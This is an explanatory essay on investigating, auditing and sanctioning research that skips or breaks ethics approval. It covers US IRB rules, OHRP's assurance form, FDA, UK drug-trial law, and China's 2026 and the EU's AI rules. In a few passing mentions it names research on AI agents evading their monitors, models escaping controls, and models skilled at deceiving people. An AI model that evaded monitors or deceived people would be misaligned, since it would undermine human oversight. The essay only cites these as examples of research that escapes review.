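# Accountability for AI research that breaks or bypasses oversight: investigations, audits and sanctions

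## What it means to do research without approval

In medicine, psychology and parts of biology, researchers need permission before they begin certain kinds of work. For example, a physician who wants to test a new drug on patients must first get approval from an ethics committee. Unapproved research is work that needed such permission and started without it. Universities, funders and regulators have ways to find such work and penalise the people responsible. Some AI research falls under these rules, but much of it does not, which raises the question of how investigations, audits and penalties could work for AI studies that break the rules or avoid them.

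The rules for research on people grew out of scandals. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on ethical review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, starts its history in 1947, when the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote ten principles for permissible experiments on people. In the United States, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the Belmont Report set out the ethical principles in 1979. The Belmont Report responded to a 40-year study in which the Public Health Service deceived Black men with syphilis and withheld the cure once it existed. Britain's first ethics committees met informally within the National Health Service from about 1966. All of these reforms assumed that a researcher was studying an identifiable person.

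### Who approves what

An ethics committee approves a study's plan for treating the people who take part. In the United States, the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and its powers come from the Common Rule, a federal policy set out in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The committee needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Before approving a plan, it must find, among other things, that the researcher has kept risks to participants low, that the likely benefits and knowledge justify those risks, and that participants will give informed consent.

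A funder approves the spending. Under the Common Rule, a federal agency may pay for covered research only if the institution has promised in writing to follow the rules (an "assurance") and, unless an exemption or waiver applies, has certified that a committee approved the project. The agency can also set its own conditions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions* (2017).

A licensing authority approves a product or an activity, and its permission is separate from the committee's. In AI health research, for example, UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* states that a study testing a medical device that poses significant risk needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it starts, whatever category of committee review applies. A team testing diagnostic software could therefore have valid committee approval and still not be allowed to begin.

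Approval at an American university works roughly like this. The researcher submits a plan to a review committee. If the plan carries minimal risk and belongs to a listed category, the chair or one experienced member can approve it alone; otherwise, a majority of the members present at a meeting must vote for it. Only the full committee can refuse a project, and it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study that the committee approved, but they cannot approve one that it did not. The research may not begin until the funder has received the university's certification of the approval.

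After approval, the committee reviews riskier projects at least once a year, may send someone to observe the work, and may suspend or end its approval. Suspensions and any serious or continuing breaches of the rules are reported to the federal agency concerned, and enforcement from outside the university usually starts with these reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute described a looser arrangement, in which committees don't have to check a project again after approving it. That description fits many low-risk studies, but it understates what American committees must do with the rest.

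### Five situations

Under the Common Rule, approval means that research may proceed "within the constraints set forth by the IRB" and by other institutional and federal requirements. A researcher who has approval can therefore still do unapproved research by going outside those constraints. Suppose a psychologist at an American university has a federal grant to study whether an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, makes lonely people more or less inclined to see real friends.

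A researcher may never apply for approval. She recruits 200 volunteers through an app and starts the study, perhaps because she is impatient or has persuaded herself that talking to a chatbot counts as a survey and is exempt. The university has no file on the project, so nobody there knows to look for it.

A researcher also acts without approval if she runs a study after a committee has rejected it. A committee might reject a chatbot study, for example, because the plan contains nothing for a volunteer who tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Cases where a researcher ignores a committee's advice are less clear. An American committee can make changes a condition of approval, but some committees elsewhere only give an opinion. A committee at the University of Zurich gave one before researchers there posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit without telling its users. A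 researcher who disregards such an opinion may have broken no rule.

She could also get approval by deception, telling the committee that every volunteer will know the companion is a machine while planning to tell half of them that it is a person. The paperwork would be in order, so to discover this an overseer would have to compare the application with what the volunteers saw on their screens.

Suppose a researcher describes her study honestly, and the ethics committee approves four weeks of conversation between adults and one named AI model. In the second week, a better model comes out that remembers earlier conversations. She switches to it and also admits some sixteen-year-olds. The work has now gone beyond its approved scope. The Code of Federal Regulations requires researchers to follow the approved plan until the committee agrees to a change, except to remove an immediate hazard to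 participants. AI projects are prone to this breach because the tools change so quickly. In *Ethics Review of AI research*, Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report a concern raised at an Oxford workshop that the best technique for a study may change between the committee's approval and the start of work.

Finally, a start-up with no federal money runs the same study on its own customers, in a place where no other law covers it. American rules on human subjects apply mostly to federally funded research, so no rule requires the company to get approval. The customers may have good reason to be angry, but the company has not done unapproved research.

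Researchers are much more to blame in some of these situations than in others. Lying to a committee is worse than misreading an exemption by mistake, so an overseer who treated every missing approval as the same offence would punish some people far too harshly and others too lightly.

### Non-compliance and misconduct

Non-compliance is the general term for breaking the rules on research oversight. *OPRS SOP 903*, the University of Illinois' procedure for handling such cases, defines it as any failure to follow the committee's policies, requirements and decisions or the federal rules on human subjects. This definition covers our psychologist's four breaches, and it also covers handing out last year's version of a consent form.

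Institutions must report serious or continuing non-compliance to the government. Illinois considers non-compliance serious when an act or omission caused significant harm, or significantly raised the chance of harm to the rights and welfare of participants. It considers non-compliance continuing when repeated lapses suggest that more will follow and that the researcher is unable or unwilling to comply. The Common Rule's list of definitions includes neither term, so institutions write their own. Two universities could therefore disagree about whether a researcher's use of the same outdated consent form forty times must be reported.

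The Illinois wording is also awkward for AI research because it measures seriousness mainly by what happens to participants. If a researcher broke the terms of an approval and so endangered only people outside the study, for example by releasing a tool for impersonating people, the breach might not count as serious.

Research misconduct is a separate offence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) defines it as fabrication (inventing data), falsification (distorting data or methods) or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. It excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The definition comes from the US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (HHS, 2024), a rule that has applied in full since January 2026. The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) recommends comparing a researcher's records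 with the accepted practices of the field to help institutions tell error from fraud.

That definition does not include lack of approval. If the psychologist skips the committee but reports her results truthfully, she has committed non-compliance but not misconduct. She would commit misconduct without non-compliance if she got approval and kept to it but invented half the data, and she would commit both if she ran the study in secret and forged the consent records. A complaint framed as misconduct can therefore fail even when everyone agrees that the study should never have started.

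### Investigation, audit and sanction

An investigation is an inquiry into what happened, and someone opens it for a reason. For example, a volunteer complains, a colleague reports a worry, or a journal editor notices that a paper names no committee. In the companion study, investigators would read the chat logs and emails and interview the psychologist.

An auditor doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing to check a project. The auditor picks projects at random or by level of risk, and checks records, systems or conduct against a standard, such as the approved plan. An audit of the university's approved AI studies might well catch the switch to a new model, and might catch the lie about the chatbot's identity if the auditor looked at the screens as well as the forms. It would miss the study that nobody submitted for approval, because an auditor who starts from the committee's files can only check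 projects that have a file.

A sanction is a penalty that follows a finding. It may be a ban on recruiting volunteers, the loss of a grant, or debarment, which bars a person or institution from public funding across the whole government for a set period. Sanctions are meant to change incentives, both for the offender and for colleagues who might be tempted to skip a slow committee review. A committee's suspension of its approval can feel like a sanction to the researcher, but it often has another purpose. For example, the committee may suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to participants, even if the researcher did nothing wrong.

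### Why much AI research never meets an ethics committee

This oversight applies only to research involving human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Someone who trains a model to find weaknesses in software, or tests whether an AI agent will evade its monitors, usually does neither.

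Whether AI research needs ethics approval depends on whether people take part, and has little to do with how much damage an AI system could cause. Two recent papers both followed the rules, but only one needed approval. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that chatbots give, people earned £9 an hour for scoring replies to fictional problems, and a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the work. *SREGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with failures in computer systems, didn't need a committee's approval because no people took part.

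Research that uses data about people often escapes review too. The Common Rule exempts the reuse of identifiable information if it is already public or is recorded so that nobody can readily identify the people in it. AI developers train models on enormous quantities of such information. PRIM&R, an American association for research ethics, adds in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* that commercial firms hold much of the data and that many of these firms are not covered by the rules at all.

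Even when a project reaches a committee, American committees are instructed that they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". So a committee that ignores the social consequences of a new surveillance technique is following the rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute made the same point more generally by separating harms to participants, faults in the integrity of the research, and effects on society. Committees deal with harms to participants, peer reviewers and whistleblowers catch some of the faults in integrity, and effects on society mostly have no reviewer. Among the projects that passed institutional review, the institute lists image-recognition systems whose makers claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from pictures. Its evidence came from published literature, workshops with 42 people and eight interviews, which is enough to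 identify the gap but not to measure how much AI research falls into it.

People outside a study can also be hurt while it is still running, and committees have more room to address this harm. Srikumar (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, counts the welfare of data workers and other non-participants among the matters that committees leave out. In *The protection of non-subjects from research harm*, SACHRP, which advises the US health secretary, urges committees to identify and reduce risks to any living person whom the research is likely to expose, whether or not that person counts as a subject. It acknowledges the worry that committees will overreach and slow research down, but does not think this excuses inattention. This is only advice, however, and it concerns individuals whom the research itself puts at risk, such as a bystander whom a test robot might hit.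 It does much less for the millions of people who might one day live with what the research made possible.

Oxford has tried to adapt its research review committees to AI. In March 2024 it held a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members, and Kerasidou and colleagues report general agreement that the existing system is a good basis for reviewing AI research. Participants wanted faster decisions, expert advisers, and a "rolling review" for projects likely to change along the way. Some also feared that committees would treat any mention of AI as a sign of high risk. The university has since begun setting up an advisory panel and a register of AI studies. Kerasidou and colleagues all attended the workshop, so they were partly judging their own system. This gives more weight to their admission that wider effects on society were "less easily actioned". They suggested that funders,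 data-access committees and the bodies that approve new technologies might be better placed to judge those effects. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose a different approach for AI in healthcare, in which oversight depends on a project's stage of development and its potential effect on people.

For now, AI researchers mostly judge the wider effects of their work themselves. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tells authors in its 2026 handbook to go through their institution's review process when people interact directly with the researchers or with a technical system. Where no formal process exists, it accepts an informal review by peers. For harm to society, it asks authors to describe the consequences they know of or anticipate, but it does not require a committee to approve the work before it begins.

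## On what legal basis overseers can act against researchers

An overseer who discovers unapproved research needs legal authority over the people responsible to act against them. Nobody had such authority over the start-up that tested a chatbot companion on its own customers, because it took no public money and broke no law. Authority can come from five sources: conditions on funding, control over which products reach the market, licensing of an activity, criminal law, and private power, such as an employer's power to dismiss.

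One American scandal involved several of these legal bases. In 2016 William Halford, a researcher at Southern Illinois University's medical school, tested an experimental herpes vaccine on people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, with private backing and no approval from an ethics committee. According to Inside Higher Ed, he also gave injections at a Holiday Inn Express, and the university's policies would have required its ethics committee to review them.

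### Conditions on funding

The US government oversees most university research on people through its grants. The health department (HHS) and fifteen other federal departments and agencies issued the current version of the Common Rule, as listed in *Revised Common Rule* from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). An institution that wants their money for such research must sign an assurance, a promise that OHRP, part of HHS, enforces. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* reports that institutions held 12,533 active assurances in February 2025.

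An institution's assurance binds its employees, students and anyone else acting on its behalf, and HHS lets the institution extend it to an outside collaborator through a written agreement. Under OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, the assurance applies only to research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports, unless the research is exempt or the agency uses a separate assurance. It therefore does not cover a study at the same institution that only a foundation funds. A company with no federal research money does not sign an assurance.

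OHRP's power comes from funding, so it can cut off money and the privileges that come with it, but it must refer a case to another agency for anything more. It can require a corrective action plan or restrict the institution's assurance. According to HHS, a restriction could suspend all HHS-supported research on people at a university until the university meets OHRP's terms, although volunteers already enrolled may continue if that is in their best interests. OHRP can also recommend that the government debar the institution or the researcher. Its list of possible outcomes does not include fines or prison terms.

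Funders can also act before a study starts, because they must first receive certification that the committee has approved it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, may award a grant but prohibit any research on people until it has accepted this certification, according to the University of Iowa's *NIH Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (February 2026).

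### The box that extended the Common Rule

Until March 2026, an American institution could give OHRP power over its privately funded research too by ticking a box on its assurance form. Kelly (2024), a compliance analyst at OHRP, explains in *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* that ticking the box applied the Common Rule to all the institution's non-exempt research on people, whoever funded it. OHRP could then investigate that research, and the institution had to report serious breaches in it. Kelly adds that institutions were often surprised to learn this.

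Southern Illinois had made the wider promise, KFF Health News' *University Under Fire for Off-the-Grid Herpes Vaccine Experiments* reported. The university first said it bore no responsibility for the vaccine trial because Halford had worked independently. HHS then asked it to determine whether he had violated its promise. According to KFF Health News, the university later acknowledged that he had broken its rules and US law, but said he had hidden this from the university. OHRP first learned of the trial from a reporter's inquiry in September 2017, according to *September 7, 2022* (2022), its letter to the medical school. Halford had died by then, so the university was the only party OHRP could still pursue.

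OHRP has now removed the box. It had signalled the change when the government revised the Common Rule, and it gave formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 13 June. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) invited comments until 14 July and described the aim as a shorter, simpler application. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) scheduled a shutdown of the filing system from 12 to 23 March to install the new version. That spring, HHS announced that the updated form, which has no box, was live. Its approval runs until the end of February 2029.

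Universities may still apply the Common Rule to all their research as a matter of internal policy. But OHRP states in its supporting statement that research covered only by such a policy "will not be subject to OHRP oversight". If a researcher at a university that has signed the new form runs a privately funded trial like Halford's, the university will have to investigate it itself. Southern Illinois at first denied responsibility for Halford's trial. OHRP has not explained in its newsletters whether a box ticked on the old form still counts until the institution renews its assurance, which it must do at least every five years.

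The savings look small beside this loss. OHRP estimated that all its changes to the form would together cut the time per application from 30 minutes to 20. The better argument for the change is that the box was always a weak basis for federal power, since a university that disliked the scrutiny could untick it. Some states also have their own laws on research outside the Common Rule. One commenter on the plan warned that removing the box would affect which protections apply in states such as Virginia. OHRP replied that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to coordinate with their state legislatures.

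### Control of the route to market

A company that never applies for a federal grant must still go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug or medical device in the United States. An FDA spokeswoman told Medical Xpress (2017) that oversight, including committee review, is "a regulatory requirement for clinical investigations subject to FDA regulations". *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, an article on research by amateurs, notes that federal rules cover privately funded studies that collect data for products regulated by the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

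The FDA can stop a trial, disqualify a researcher from testing unapproved products, and refuse to consider data from a trial that no ethics committee reviewed. For a company, losing the data can be worse than a fine, because it may have to pay to repeat the whole trial. This threat can work even when the trial takes place abroad. Halford's business partner planned to submit the St Kitts data to the FDA, hoping to get the vaccine approved. Medical Xpress reported that many researchers doubted the agency's head would approve a vaccine on such evidence.

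The FDA's power over researchers depends on the product and on the researcher's goals. A researcher who only wants to publish or satisfy his curiosity loses little if the FDA rejects his data. A firm whose product is neither a drug nor a medical device doesn't need the agency's approval. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* discusses whether marketing or education studies that use portable brain scanners outside hospitals might escape federal oversight, even though the FDA regulates the scanners. The FDA can regulate AI software that diagnoses cancer, but probably not a chatbot companion unless its maker offers it as a treatment for a condition such as depression.

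Timing is also a problem, because if the researcher tells the FDA nothing until he applies for approval, his volunteers will already have taken the risk.

### Licences for the activity

A licensing law bars anyone without a licence from doing the activity it covers, regardless of who funds the work or whether anyone hopes to sell the result.

In Britain, creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body generally requires a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Whittington Health, a London hospital trust, lists the authority among the bodies whose approval researchers may need, and describes it as responsible for work on embryos, eggs and sperm. A research licence specifies the project and the premises, and names a person responsible for what happens there. The authority can inspect the laboratory, attach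 conditions to the licence, and suspend or revoke it. Doing this work without a required licence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

A licence therefore gives an overseer much finer control than a criminal ban alone. An inspector who finds sloppy records can add a condition to the licence or suspend the work without persuading a jury. The regulator also knows where the licensed laboratories are, whereas OHRP does not know where privately funded research takes place.

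The weakness of licensing is that it covers only the research a legislature has defined as needing a licence. Embryo research is fairly easy to control this way because embryos are rare, physical, and come mostly from clinics that need licences themselves. Software is much harder to control because anyone with a copy of a model's files can experiment on it. Licensing might work better for training the largest models, since that takes a lot of specialised computing equipment.

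### Criminal law

In Britain, it is a crime to start a drug trial without approval. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* forbid anyone to start a trial, cause one to start, or conduct one unless an ethics committee has given a favourable opinion and the medicines regulator has authorised the trial. Nobody may recruit or advertise for volunteers before the committee has given that opinion.

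The government overhauled these rules with *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, in force since 28 April 2026. A trial's sponsor now normally sends one combined application to the committee and the regulator, and it is still an offence to start a trial before both have approved it. The amendments also made it an offence for a sponsor not to request permission for a substantial change to an approved trial, or for anyone to give materially false information in such a request.

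If the psychologist from the companion study had been testing a pill in Britain, it would have been a crime to start without an application or after a refusal, and a separate offence to lie to the committee. Her switch to a better model halfway through, if treated as a switch to a stronger pill, would have needed a fresh request, and she could have been prosecuted for not making one. For drug trials, British law therefore covers every kind of unapproved research she carried out, and the committee's opinion is more than advice.

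*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* set a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine. In less serious cases, the regulator can instead send an infringement notice listing what the offender must fix and by when. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Once they produce enough evidence to raise this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The 2025 amendments changed neither the defence nor the maximum penalties.

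So the law applies equally to professors, chief executives and hobbyists, and it can punish people who have no grant or licence to lose. But it covers only trials of medicines. It does not cover someone in Britain who tests a manipulative chatbot on volunteers, though data protection law or other statutes may apply. Prosecutors must also meet a much higher standard of proof than a funder withholding a grant.

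### Employers, journals and platforms

Private organisations have power over researchers who need something from them. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* reports that most academic institutions apply federal research rules to every study of people on campus. A university can suspend or dismiss an employee who ignores its policy. Southern Illinois applied its own rules when its review committee found Halford's activities in "serious noncompliance", but by then Halford was no longer an employee it could discipline.

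Journals, online platforms and AI companies can act against researchers without needing a statute, and can do so within days. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* reports that most scientific journals require papers on studies of people to describe the ethical oversight or explain why none was needed. An editor can reject a paper that does neither adequately, or retract it later. Platforms can close the accounts of researchers who experiment on their users, and an AI company can cut off a customer who uses its model for such experiments.

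Overseers may also be unwilling or unable to act. A company's managers are unlikely to punish an employee for a study they ordered, and a journal has no power over a firm that keeps its results secret. Even a university's power over its own staff has limits. *An Ethics Framework for Evaluating Ownership Practices in Biomedical Citizen Science* discusses PersonalPRS, a health project in which members of the public take part. Its leaders belonged to institutions that might well apply the Common Rule to all their research, but those institutions did not appear to be connected closely enough to the project for the rule to apply.

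### One experiment, three researchers

If someone injects 20 volunteers with an experimental vaccine without seeking an ethics committee's approval, the overseer's options depend heavily on who gave the injections.

| Legal basis | University with federal grants | Company with no public money | Individual at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition (US) | OHRP can act if federal money supports the trial, but under the new form it cannot if a private donor pays | No hold | No hold |
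| Route to market (FDA) | Strong if the university hopes to see the vaccine sold | Strong, because the company needs approval to sell | Weak if the individual has no plans to sell |
| Licence (UK embryo law) | None over a vaccine; full control if the experiment used embryos | Same | Same |
| Criminal statute (UK drug trials) | Up to two years in prison for those responsible | Same | Same |
| Private power | Suspension, dismissal, rejection by journals | Journals and platforms, if the company needs them | Platforms, and journals if the individual wants to publish |

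The British entries apply to experiments in Britain. In the United States, an individual experimenting at home faces little risk of action by anyone but the FDA.

If the study tests the chatbot companion instead of the vaccine, the British drug law no longer applies, and the FDA's requirement applies only if the companion is a medical device. The university still has to answer to OHRP if a federal grant pays for the study, and is bound by its own policies if one doesn't. The company and the individual are subject mainly to platforms' rules and to general law, such as privacy and fraud law.

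### Are funding conditions enough?

Leaving enforcement to funders may be reasonable, because an agency can add a condition to next year's grants without new legislation and stop paying without proving a crime. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule to strengthen these powers across the government. According to Brownstein's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), the rule would standardise additional grounds for ending a grant midway and add a way to suspend one temporarily.

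Funders also have a great deal of leverage over universities, because one researcher's breach can endanger everyone else's grants. This gives universities good reason to supervise their staff closely. In Scientific American's *University Was Tipped Off to Possible Unauthorized Trials of Herpes Vaccine*, Robert Klitzman, a bioethicist at Columbia University, said that OHRP could halt all research at Southern Illinois and that the NIH could freeze the university's funding, even though Halford's work had no federal money. IFLScience's *Shady Herpes Vaccine Trial by Rogue Scientist Could Cost University Millions* reported that $15 million in federal research funding was at risk.

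This leverage is weaker than it appears. Halting all of a university's research would punish hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong and might interrupt patients' treatment, so an agency will hesitate to do it over one rogue study. OHRP also had authority over Halford's privately funded trial only because the university had voluntarily granted it.

Rules that are easy to make are also easy to change. OHRP narrowed its own reach by revising a form, and the first public consultation drew comments from two people. The government can also use its grants to pursue aims unrelated to protecting volunteers. The 2026 proposal would require grant recipients to check their employees' right to work through a federal database and would restrict some foreign collaborations. It met far more resistance than OHRP's form did. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that wrote a guide for universities on how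 to respond, counted more than 37,000 comments and thought officials would need more time to review them all than the planned start date of 1 October 2026 allowed. If researchers come to see funding conditions as a political weapon, they may be less willing to report their own mistakes to their funders.

The most serious objection is that funding conditions miss the work that many people worry about most. Private companies train the most capable AI models and do much of the research on them, largely with money from investors and customers. If a company published a study in which it had secretly manipulated a million users, OHRP would have no grant to suspend. Funding conditions are a good way to oversee universities, and building a new system for academic studies they already cover would be wasteful, but they can't provide the same oversight of frontier AI research.

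Governments also buy AI services, and could refuse to buy from any company that doesn't submit all its research to outside review. This would in effect bring back OHRP's box and make it compulsory for contractors. It might well work on a company that depends on government customers, but a company with enough private customers could turn the contract down.

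## Laws that govern AI research, and what they punish

China, the European Union and several American states now have laws that bind AI developers whether or not they take public money. Most of these laws regulate what companies release and disclose. China is the exception because it requires approval for a wide range of AI research, although it has no specific fine for researchers who go ahead without approval.

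### Approval, reporting and audit

A researcher who must obtain approval breaks the law by starting before it is granted, even if nobody is harmed. A developer with a duty to report makes its own decisions but must tell an authority or the public certain things, such as how it assesses risks or that a model has escaped its controls. It breaks the law if it withholds this information or lies about it. A developer with a duty to be audited must open its records or systems to an outsider. Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

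Like the start-up with the chatbot companion, a California company that trains a dangerous model and reports everything correctly has not done unapproved research, because no state law required it to get permission.

| Law | Approval before research | Reporting | Outside checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI ethics measures (2026) | Yes, if the work may pose ethical risks | Changes in risk; yearly reports | Government-convened experts for listed projects | None of its own |
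| EU AI Act: tests in real-world conditions | Yes, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents; end of the test | Unannounced inspections | Mostly left to national law |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | No | Notice of the most powerful models; serious incidents | The AI Office can test models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | No | Safety framework; incidents within 15 days | No audit duty | $1 million per violation |
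| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | No audit duty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### China's approval system

According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, China's industry ministry and nine other government bodies adopted trial measures on 20 March 2026 for AI ethics review. They published the measures in early April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

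The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that do AI work must set up an AI ethics committee, and the leader of each risky project must apply to it. Institutions without a suitable committee and researchers without an institution must use an outside "service centre".

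The duty therefore depends on the risks of the work, not on who funds it or whether anyone counts as a human subject. In China, the start-up that tested a chatbot companion on its own customers would probably have needed approval. An engineer who trains a model to find software weaknesses might need it too, although no American ethics committee would normally see the project.

An application must describe the algorithms, the sources of data and money, the testing methods and the expected users. It must also assess the ethical risks and include a plan for emergencies. At least five committee members then meet to consider it. Among other things, they must ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether users can control and intervene in the system, and whether its logs are good enough to trace what happened at each stage. Such logs would also help anyone who later investigated the project.

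The committee must approve an application, require changes or refuse it within 30 calendar days of accepting it for review, though it can take longer on complex cases. A researcher who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has merit, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

Some projects also need "expert re-examination", a second review by specialists whom a ministry or provincial government convenes. The measures list three kinds of system:

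- systems integrating humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The institution's own committee must approve the project first. The experts then have 30 days to give their opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on that opinion. A listed project could therefore take two months to approve, even without an extension.

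The list's second entry might cover most large language models, because almost any capable chatbot can influence public opinion. But the list does not mention models that help with hacking or biological weapons, or experiments that test whether an AI agent will evade its monitors. Such projects may need only the ordinary review, which is done by a committee inside the institution that wants to do the work.

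The measures also exempt activities from expert review if they already need registration, filing or a licence, as long as that process includes ethical requirements. China has such processes for generative AI services, and Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. If regulators read the exemption broadly, the developers of many of the best-known Chinese models could skip the expert review. The measures don't specify whether a developer can rely on a filing that it will make only when the product is ready, long after the research has started.

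After approving a project, the committee must normally review it at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the list. The project leader must promptly report any change in ethical risk, and the committee can suspend or end the work. These rules suit AI research fairly well. If the psychologist in the companion study wanted to switch to a better model halfway through, two committee members could approve the switch as a minor change without a full meeting. If the new model's memory of earlier conversations made volunteers more dependent on it, she would have to report the added risk.

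The main weakness in China's general rules on ethics in science comes at the first step, because the project leader applies for review only if a risk assessment finds that the rules cover the work. The institution's committee designs the assessment method and guides researchers in using it, but it can't easily correct an assessment that it never sees. A researcher who persuades herself that her project is harmless will not apply, much like an American researcher who decides that her study is exempt.

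### Penalties in China

Article 32 of the 2026 measures refers violations to other laws for punishment and names four of those laws. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European firms that follow Chinese standards, confirms that the measures have no penalty structure of their own.

The general rules, in force since December 2023, define the offence more clearly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Violations under Article 47 include doing research without the required approval, obtaining approval through fraud or forgery, and going beyond the approved scope. The article covers all the psychologist's breaches, since a study that a committee has refused also lacks approval. These older rules apply to any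 matter the 2026 measures don't address, so Article 47 should apply to AI research too. But Article 47 also leaves the penalty to other "laws, administrative regulations, and relevant provisions".

The Science and Technology Progress Law fits unapproved research best of the four laws that Article 32 names. In CSET's translation, Article 112 requires the researcher's institution or the responsible government department to order a correction when research violates scientific ethics. If the project received government money or produced illegal income, the department must also end the work, recover the money and confiscate the income. In serious cases, it must publicise the breach and temporarily bar the offenders from government-funded research and from applying for licences for the activity. Officials can also enter serious offenders in a database of research dishonesty. The law allows further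 administrative penalties but does not specify a fine for ethics breaches.

These penalties would badly hurt a university researcher but might affect a private company much less. Suppose a company uses its own money to train a model to sway public opinion, never applies for approval and earns nothing from the result. The department could order it to remedy the violation, name it publicly and bar it from future grants and licences. If the company doesn't want grants, only the loss of licences and the bad publicity are likely to matter to it.

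The other three laws allow much larger fines. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in 2025, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst breaches. But these laws punish mishandling data and poor security. Regulators would struggle to use them against a company that handled its data lawfully and kept its systems secure but never went to an ethics committee.

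The suspect's institution is first responsible for investigating. If the suspect is the institution or one of its leaders, the case goes to the government department above it or, if there is none, to the provincial science department. For publicly funded projects, the body that manages the funding organises the investigation. A company must therefore investigate its own staff for work that its managers may have wanted, unless someone reports the managers to the government as suspects too.

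As of early December 2026, Chinese authorities do not appear to have announced any penalty for AI research that skipped ethics review. This proves little about the 2026 measures, because authorities are still building the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry had started a pilot programme, whose tasks included helping institutions set up committees. The ministry was still organising trials in several cities in late August, according to a Beijing News report by 姜 (2026), *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*. The lack of cases under the 2023 rules is more significant, because they have covered AI for three years. Authorities may have punished people without publicising it, but unpublicised penalties will not deter other researchers.

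China has acted against AI companies for other reasons. Police inspected AI firms across the country in 2026 and found problems with training data at more than 60% of them, Global Times reported. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes a separate campaign, begun in April, in which the regulator removed more than 14,000 AI products from the internet. It was looking for breaches such as failure to register large models and poor labelling of AI-generated content. Both campaigns enforced rules on data, security and products, and neither checked whether an ethics committee had approved the research.

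Biomedical cases give a better idea of how China might treat an AI researcher. In the South China Morning Post's *Stem cell study in Nature didn’t have ethical approval, Chinese academy says* (2023), an official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that one of its researchers had falsified paperwork to make it look as if his study had been approved. The academy gave him a warning, suspended him from supervising postgraduates for a year and cut some of his funding. The official called prior review a "red line", but the penalty was mild for skipping review and faking the approval.

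Shanghai was much harsher after a child died in a gene-editing study. According to Global Times' *Shanghai probes gene-editing study after child's death*, two researchers lost their jobs, received five-year bans from science programmes and were listed in the database of serious violations. That study did have committee approval, but it was based on insufficient safety evidence, and the researchers had not promptly passed on worrying results from primate tests. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a death matters more to the authorities than a missing approval. Researchers whose AI experiment breaks the rules without injuring anyone identifiable might receive little more than a warning.

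### The EU's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts most research. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amended Act keeps two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into use.

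The second exemption matters more for companies because it does not require a scientific purpose. A company can train a model, find that it is dangerously good at deceiving people, and keep experimenting in its own laboratory without breaching the Act. Other EU laws, including data protection law, still apply. Supporters can reasonably argue that regulators should not supervise every experiment by students and start-ups, since most harm nobody. That argument is weaker for the largest developers, whose experiments may be risky even before a product goes on sale.

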